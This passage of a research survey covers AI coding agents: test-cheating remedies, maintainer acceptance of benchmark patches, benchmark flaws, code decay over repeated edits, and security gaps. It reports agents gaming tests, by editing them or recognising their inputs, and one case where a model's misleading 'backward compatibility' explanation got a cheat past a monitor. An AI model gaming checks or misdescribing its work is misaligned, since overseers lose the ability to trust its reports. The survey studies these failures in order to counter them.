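| Option to hand the task to a person | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, repository tasks | 54 | 9 |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Zhong and colleagues | o3, repository tasks | 49 | 12 |
| Warning from an honest agent | Vaid | GPT-5.6 Luna, unlabelled cheat | 64 | 21 |
| Note that an audit reversed the acceptance | Vaid | GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted cheat | 96 | 68 |
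| Penalty for cheating during training | Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 38 | 15 |

Instructions are easy to add, but their effect varies. The wording that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems still left o3 cheating on 33% of them, and it reduced GPT-5's cheating much less in repositories. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person worked better there and only slightly reduced performance on normal tasks. It gives the agent an honest alternative when it would otherwise have to keep going until the code passes or time runs out. Claude Opus 4.1 benefited much less from this option than the OpenAI models did.

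Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer normal tasks because they lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only kept that feedback and stopped agents from editing the tests. This was most effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it can't stop a program from recognising the test inputs. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only wherever possible. A project can also do both, giving the agent some read-only tests and holding others back for the final decision.

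When agents worked in teams, a warning in the team chat worked well while the cheat had no label, but once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. He didn't test this suggestion, or whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

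In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, removing cheats from the training examples kept cheating near zero, and the model solved more puzzles than under any other remedy. But someone has to identify the cheats first, which is easy for number puzzles and hard for large programs. Penalizing cheating also worked, without harming the model's real performance. Strict warnings in the training prompts suppressed cheating too, but the model stopped solving the puzzles altogether.

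A second model can check the finished work for cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. One missed case involved Django's database settings. The task was to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to still take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that met this requirement and described it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

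Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheating solutions got through when either the coding agent or a separate agent reviewed the code before delivery, but the separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions too.

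## How much test-passing code maintainers would accept

Maintainers can still reject a patch that passes fair tests without cheating. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a direct test of how often this happens.

### A blind review of 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

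The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub much as they would in their normal work, either accepting it or requesting changes. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The human patches were 47 of the original fixes, which the projects had already merged, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated most of the others as nearly ready, so part of their disagreement with the original decisions was about small changes.

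If a reviewer turns down a third of the fixes that a project really did merge, a raw acceptance rate makes AI patches look worse than they are. METR therefore divided each model's rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = share of attempts accepted / 0.68

Attempts that fail the tests count as rejected. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

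By METR's counts, about 56 of every 100 attempts pass the tests. Maintainers accept about 21 of those, or about 31 after the adjustment. That leaves about 25 passing attempts, a little under half, that maintainers would not merge.

"About half" is a loose estimate, because the 68% rate for human fixes comes from only 47 decisions and METR's margins of error leave out that uncertainty. A rough 95% interval for the human rate is 55% to 81%. Maintainers would merge about two-thirds of the passing AI patches if the true rate is 55%, and a little under half if it is 81%. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the human rate too high and the AI patches look worse by comparison.

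The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation could reflect a strict reviewer as much as a strict project.

### Why the maintainers asked for changes

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs of their own, and some fixed it but broke other code. Both kinds are false passes. The rest worked but fell short on code quality, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions.

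The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passing patches had poor code quality, so acceptance barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. The type of problem matters because a reviewer can usually describe a style problem in a comment, while a bug that the tests missed may reach users.

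METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one chance to submit, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers didn't have continuous integration (the automatic checks that a project runs on each pull request), but METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR made the review more lenient by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

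The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Over the period studied, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR includes only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The data therefore don't establish whether the gap was widening or closing, or how large it is for the models of late 2026.

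### Benchmark tests also reject good patches

The maintainers' rejections suggest that benchmark scores are too high, but faulty tests can also make them too low. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked at 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

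In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. The tests for one change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a patch that calls the function anything else fails with an import error, even if it works. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

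The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 tasks, picked because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

Memorised solutions raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of Django. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for Django's username bug, including the `\Z`, when OpenAI gave it only the task's identifier.

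OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorised solutions. It later audited that benchmark, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. The second review, in which five engineers examined each task, found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

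Some tests were too strict, but others could raise scores because they checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute only about 70 points, so at least about ten of the best model's 80 points must come from broken tasks. A pass on those may reflect a weak test, a lucky guess at an unstated requirement or a memory of the original fix.

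### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them the 31 failing patches, and they found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues covered. This result seems hard to reconcile with an audit that found faulty tests in most of the tasks it examined.

The results differ partly because the two groups were answering different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's description and tests were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or it may work but be too untidy to merge. METR's count of wrongly rejected patches would include neither.

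The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, which is a reason to suspect the test. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and weaker models fail many tasks whose tests are sound. The sample is also small enough that one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

METR's main result changed little when it corrected for the one case in 27. The same correction could be larger today, because as models improve they fail fewer of the fair tasks, and the unfair ones make up more of the remaining failures. Readers can therefore learn little about those failures from a score near the top of an old benchmark. METR's result also indicates that many of the successes would need more work.

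### A benchmark built from maintainers' objections

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

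The grading combines several checks:

- Hidden tests check the program's behaviour. Where a task allows many designs, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and structure the agent chose, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they have to fail.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that touch more than they need to.
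- A language model reads the diff for readability and fit with the codebase.

One task is to add a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever a C++ program prints a warning. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But the maintainer made this a blocker, because if somebody later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

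Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set, whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, it checks whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code nearby, as with Django's two username validators.

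| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The harder version 2.0 separates models that scored similarly on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra led Grok 4.7 by less than six points on version 1.1 and leads it by 14 on version 2.0.

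These scores combine how often a model clears every blocker with how well those attempts meet the weighted criteria, so they aren't acceptance rates. A model could score 45.5% by clearing every blocker on half its attempts and meeting 91% of the weighted criteria on those, or by clearing them on 60% and meeting about 76%. The share of attempts without a blocking fault must be at least as high as the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that Cognition reports this pass rate separately, and that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly look up solutions online.

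Newer models have come out since October. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, but this doesn't show how well either model does. Cognition's comparison of the two versions also leaves out Anthropic's Fable models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Claude Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164, on an index that combines software-engineering benchmarks.

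FrontierCode probably comes closer to a maintainer's judgement than tests alone do, but its accuracy is hard for outsiders to check because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they apply that figure to false passes in one place and to all grading errors in another. The maintainers also wrote the criteria in advance and don't read each patch, so a fault that nobody foresaw can still get through.

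### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five agents made to real projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The projects merged 82.6% of those from Codex, 65.2% from Cursor, 59.0% from Claude Code, 53.8% from Devin and 43.0% from GitHub Copilot.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 71.5% of what appear to be the same pull requests were merged. That average mostly reflects Codex, which opened almost two-thirds of them. The other four agents together had a merge rate of about 51%.

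Merge rates also varied by the kind of work. Projects merged 84% of the documentation changes but only 64% of the bug fixes and 55% of the performance improvements. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that, even among bug fixes alone, rates ranged from 81.6% for Codex to 42.4% for Copilot. More than a fifth of Copilot's fixes were still open, so its final rate may be higher.

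These numbers don't rank the agents by code quality, because they can also depend on which attempts become pull requests. Half of Codex's pull requests had a decision in under an hour, compared with a median of 13 hours for Copilot's. If a developer checks an agent's work privately and opens pull requests only for the successful attempts, the merge rate will be high and the reviews short. Another agent may open a pull request for every attempt. The order also changes with the sample, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first.

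*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests for infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose use the submitter had not disclosed, and 78.9% of those from people. Within the same repository, however, the agents' rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than the human rate. Their overall rate was higher largely because they worked in repositories that merge a larger share of all pull requests.

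People's pull requests also did better in other comparisons within projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human-written ones from the same authors. For performance fixes, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds that somebody other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests in both groups, so the difference arises when a reviewer decides whether to approve.

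Many merges happen without a third party's approval. Of the human-written performance fixes that lacked it, 61% were merged anyway, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of the agent-written ones. A merge can therefore mean that a careful reviewer liked the code, or only that the author had permission to merge it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that attributes of the submitter predicted merging better than anything else it measured, for both people and agents.

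Merge rates are still evidence that projects accept large amounts of agent-written code. They can't show how often an agent's first attempt is good enough, because nobody counts the attempts that never became pull requests.

### Time to a finished change

A developer may not mind that half of an agent's patches need more work if fixing them takes less time than writing the code by hand. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

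That result applies to the tools available at the time. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

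METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

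Even the hours are hard to count because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so a shorter time didn't always mean they had done the same work faster.

An outside analysis of the data fits METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Those are the tasks people were most likely to withhold.

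Longer reviews can also offset some of the time saved in writing code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The companies chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers time spent reviewing code as well as writing it.

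METR has since tried giving everyone the same task so that developers can't pick their own. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot only compares the two models and can't update the 19% slowdown from 2025. METR also measured results by the script's speed, and no maintainer decided whether to merge the code.

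None of these studies compares how often maintainers accept code from one-shot generation and from an edit loop. METR's reviewers saw only patches from agents, the GitHub figures have no one-shot group, and the trials varied the developer's access to AI or the choice of model. A fair comparison would give the same model the same issues, with and without the ability to run code and revise it, and have maintainers review both sets of patches blind. Lin and colleagues came close when they banned test runs, but they judged the patches by the benchmark's tests, not by maintainer review.

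## What repeated editing does to a codebase

Once a project merges a patch, every later change has to work with that code. Edits that are each sensible on their own can together leave a program that is hard to change.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a tool that searches Python files. The agent writes Python-specific code wherever the search needs it:

```python
if path.endswith(".py"):
    matches = search_python(text, rule)
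```

The next request is for JavaScript and C++, so the agent adds two more branches. Then the tool has to match code by its structure as well as its text. This works differently in each language, so another function gets three branches. Automatic corrections add more branches. When the programmer asks for Go, Rust and Java, the agent has to find and extend each of these places or rewrite the tool. If the agent had started with a table linking each file type to a parser (the code that works out a program's structure), supporting another language would mostly have meant adding one parser and one line in the table. Tests of the original Python version can't distinguish the two designs, because both give the right answers.

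### Agents extending their own code

The search tool is one of 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure this kind of decline. The problems have 196 steps in total, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and the files it left at the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. The specification covers only what a user could observe, such as commands and their output, so the agent has to design the program's internal structure. It never sees the tests or their results. In SWE-bench, by contrast, every task starts from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own design.

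Under the strict score, a checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the study, with 14.8%. It reached 28.1% when the earlier tests didn't count, and 66.8% on the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification explicitly describes. No model solved all the checkpoints of any problem. The strict score is harsh because a mistake at the second checkpoint, if it isn't repaired, makes the program fail every later checkpoint too.

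Orlanski and colleagues measured the code's quality separately from its correctness. Their measure of erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions plus one. Each function f gets a "mass" that also depends on its number of lines of source code (SLOC):

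mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 2 and a mass of 8, erosion is 200/280, or 0.71. Splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not the result was easier to understand.

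Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

The researchers wrote 137 patterns to detect wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that matches several patterns counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The tool first used Python's standard component for reading command-line options, but by the end the model had replaced that with a hand-written loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

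The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Both changes could have causes other than the code's declining quality, because later checkpoints also involve larger programs and may have harder requirements.

### How people's code compares

Orlanski and colleagues applied their measures to 473 open-source Python repositories to find out whether human projects decline in the same way. They sampled up to 30 commits (recorded changes) from each repository's history. In the table, a step is a checkpoint for agents and a sampled commit for people.

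| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The levels are easier to compare than the rates, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program while a commit may change a few lines of a mature one. Comparing levels is still imperfect. The researchers chose many of their wasteful patterns from code that agents had written, so the measure may miss habits that are more common in people. A high score can also reflect a design choice. Hugging Face's popular Transformers library scores 0.451 for verbosity, above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Human programmers weren't asked to solve the 36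 problems, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the kind of program.

Asking for better code made it cleaner at the start. One prompt listed habits to avoid, including enormous functions and needless checks, and another told the agent to plan first and tidy up afterwards. With the list, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models in this experiment, the list lowered the strict score by an average of 2.4 points and the planning prompt by 3.6, and the prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%. The code still generally got worse as editing continued. Only GPT-5.4 with the list finished with cleaner code than it began with.

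Newer models have barely raised the best score. The table gives figures from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
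| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3 | 67.9 | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8 | 65.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196. The top score has barely risen, which is odd given how much the same models have improved elsewhere. Part of the reason may be that the specification leaves some edge cases unstated, and even a stronger model can't always guess which ones the tests will check.

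Code quality has changed more than correctness. Astra's verbosity is lower than the average for the human repositories, although the two figures may not be exactly comparable because the leaderboard describes a larger set of wasteful patterns than the paper. Its erosion is still well above the human average. More reasoning seems to produce tidier code without solving more checkpoints. At the higher reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but it cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

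### What happens to AI-written code after a merge

Unlike the benchmark, real projects usually have reviewers. If agents' code deteriorates in those projects too, maintainers will probably have to reverse or rework it more often.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days. It uses the same agent pull requests whose merge rates appear above, which come from a dataset that labels each one with the agent that opened it. It compares them with 4,027 pull requests that people made during the same months in 810 repositories where agents were also active.

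| Author | Later reverts (%) |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1 |
| Claude Code | 10.5 |
| Cursor | 11.4 |
| People | 11.5 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5 |
| Devin | 14.5 |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. On this evidence, agents' code doesn't need unusual amounts of repair, but the measure is crude. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and looked for commits to that file whose messages suggested a reversal. Such a commit may have reversed somebody else's work on the file. Most of the agents' pull requests also came from outside the 810 shared repositories, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between projects.

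He also counted follow-up commits to that file per 100 lines of the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the difference in pull request size is enough to account for nearly all of this gap. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, while the human median was 52, and dividing the commits to one file by the size of the whole change makes large pull requests look stable.

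Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a different method and reached a less favourable result in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. In samples they checked by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files fitted the description. They matched this code with human code of similar size in the same language, taken from the same repository and usually a nearby folder, and written before the repository's first known use of AI.

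The AI-written and human code had nearly the same structure. Many differences in complexity were statistically significant but tiny. Duplicated lines were less common in the AI-written code (14%) than in the human code (28%), whereas duplication had been the main source of growing verbosity in SlopCodeBench. People could select and rewrite the AI-written code before adding it to their projects, which the researchers suggest narrowed the gap.

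Within both 30 and 90 days, though, the AI-written code had more edits by more people, and it was slightly more likely to need a fix. A minority of the commits needed most of the extra work.

This difference may be exaggerated because Mao and colleagues took the human code from periods when a repository's size was stable, and code tends to change less then. Most of their sample is also ChatGPT code that somebody chose to label as such, which may have little in common with a pull request from a current agent. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, so neither study covers the models that developers use now.

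### Whether messy code makes agents fail

Cleaner code might help an agent finish more tasks, or only help it finish them with less work. To separate these effects, Trivedi and Schmitt (*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, 2026) made six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in cleanliness. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean repository by copying logic into several places, merging small functions into large ones and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy one. The researchers judged cleanliness with SonarQube, a program that flags suspect code. Both work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, so they had an interest in finding that cleanliness matters.

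Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner codebase of a pair and ten times on the messier one, for 660 attempts in total. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no visible difference to success. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

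The effect of cleaner code depended on the task. The agent read 10.7% fewer tokens when a change spanned several parts of a program, but 1.8% more when the work centred on one complicated function. Splitting up such a function sometimes let the agent search for the right piece by name. In one Java library, the cleanup had broken up two functions that were each several hundred lines long, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens to add a feature there. Elsewhere the cleanup added helper functions around a complicated piece of code without simplifying it, which gave the agent more to read.

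These averages come from noisy data. Among ten attempts at the same task, the one that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Excluding six control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens with the cleaner code on 16 tasks and more on 11. A 7% saving is therefore plausible for this agent, but it isn't a reliable estimate for other projects.

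The experiment also had little chance of detecting a loss of reliability. More than 90% of the tests passed on both sides, so clean code had hardly any room to do better. The hidden tests covered the requested change, and the researchers didn't check whether the agent had broken anything else. Tangled or duplicated code, such as Django's two username validators, would be likely to cause that kind of breakage. And each attempt was a single change, with no later edits to build on it.

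### Untidy code or inherited mistakes

SlopCodeBench covers a long series of edits, and the link between untidiness and failure is weak there too. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, practically zero. Erosion correlated somewhat more strongly with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167), but the number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

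Agents may fail later requests mainly because the code they start from is already wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent agents chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real Python projects. For each request, the agent started a new conversation with the code left by the previous request, and it never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests. Only 51% of the chains ended with a program that passed every test.

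The agents completed about 95% of the requests when given each one separately, starting from sound code. At a constant 95%, only about 36% of 20-request chains would have no failures (0.95^20). The measured share was 39%, so a long chain can fail even if the individual requests don't get harder.

Earlier mistakes made later requests harder to complete. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests that built on no failed requests, but 61.1% of those that built on three or more. Who had written the code mattered much less. On code that had passed all its tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 91.2% of requests when it had written the code and 94.8% when the project's developers had. The difference was under four points for every agent in this comparison. A message that a request had failed, with no further detail and one chance to repair it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

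*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern by running each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work, but did equally well when that work still passed all the earlier tests. None of the six properties measured, including the earlier change's size and complexity, predicted which tasks agents would fail because of their own earlier code. Each series had only three small changes, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, so clutter had little time to build up.

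Individual cases still resemble that of the search tool. One task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks the `xrange` function that the library used. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, changed only the calls that the task exercised. The same agent completed a later task when it started from the developer's version, but failed it when it started from its own.

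*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger negative effect in an earlier experiment. The researchers deleted functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then tried to resolve a benchmark issue starting from either the rewritten code or the original human code. They usually did worse with the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful attempt started from the human code 64% of the time.

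These losses were more common when the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors, for example by returning an empty value where the original reported a failure. The existing tests didn't detect these changes, so at least some of the losses came from false passes and not from untidy code. Neither the length nor the complexity of the rewritten functions explained the losses. The benchmark's issues and tests were also developed from the human code, which may have given that code an advantage. The penalty may have been larger than in Cuadron and Gupta's chains because the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were older.

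To show that untidy code causes faults, an experiment would have to vary the untidiness while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Researchers could take a program that an agent had edited many times, confirm that it passed a thorough set of tests, and make a tidier copy that behaved the same way, even on bad input. The same agents would then make the same 20 changes to each version, and hidden tests would check both new and old features after every change. Researchers would repeat the whole process several times. If the agents introduced more faults into the untidy version, and more still into an even untidier one, untidiness would be the likely cause. Human programmers would need a separate trial, because they can't reread a 240-line function in seconds as an agent can.

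## Security flaws in code that works

Ordinary tests rarely cover the unexpected inputs that attackers look for, so a coding tool that stops revising when its tests pass can leave a security flaw in place.

### Why ordinary tests miss security flaws

Suppose a website lets visitors download reports from one folder, and an agent writes this function:

```python
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path("/srv/site/reports")

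def download(name):
    return (FOLDER / name).read_bytes()
```

The agent's tests request a report that exists and check its contents, then request one that doesn't and check that the function raises an error. Both pass. But in a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a visitor who asks for `../settings.ini` receives the site's settings file, which may contain passwords. This type of flaw is called path traversal. The corrected function works out where the path really leads and refuses anything outside the folder:

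```python
def download(name):
    folder = FOLDER.resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise PermissionError("file is outside the reports folder")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

Both versions give the same result for every legitimate request, so the agent's tests don't reveal the difference. A security test has to make an illegitimate request and check that it fails, and it covers only the attempts somebody thought of. A hasty fix might reject any name containing `..`, but a full path such as `/srv/site/settings.ini` would still get through. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote the forbidden path in several ways when they tested programs for path traversal.

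Users also report a broken download quickly, whereas a missing check bothers nobody until someone exploits it.

### Features that people once got wrong

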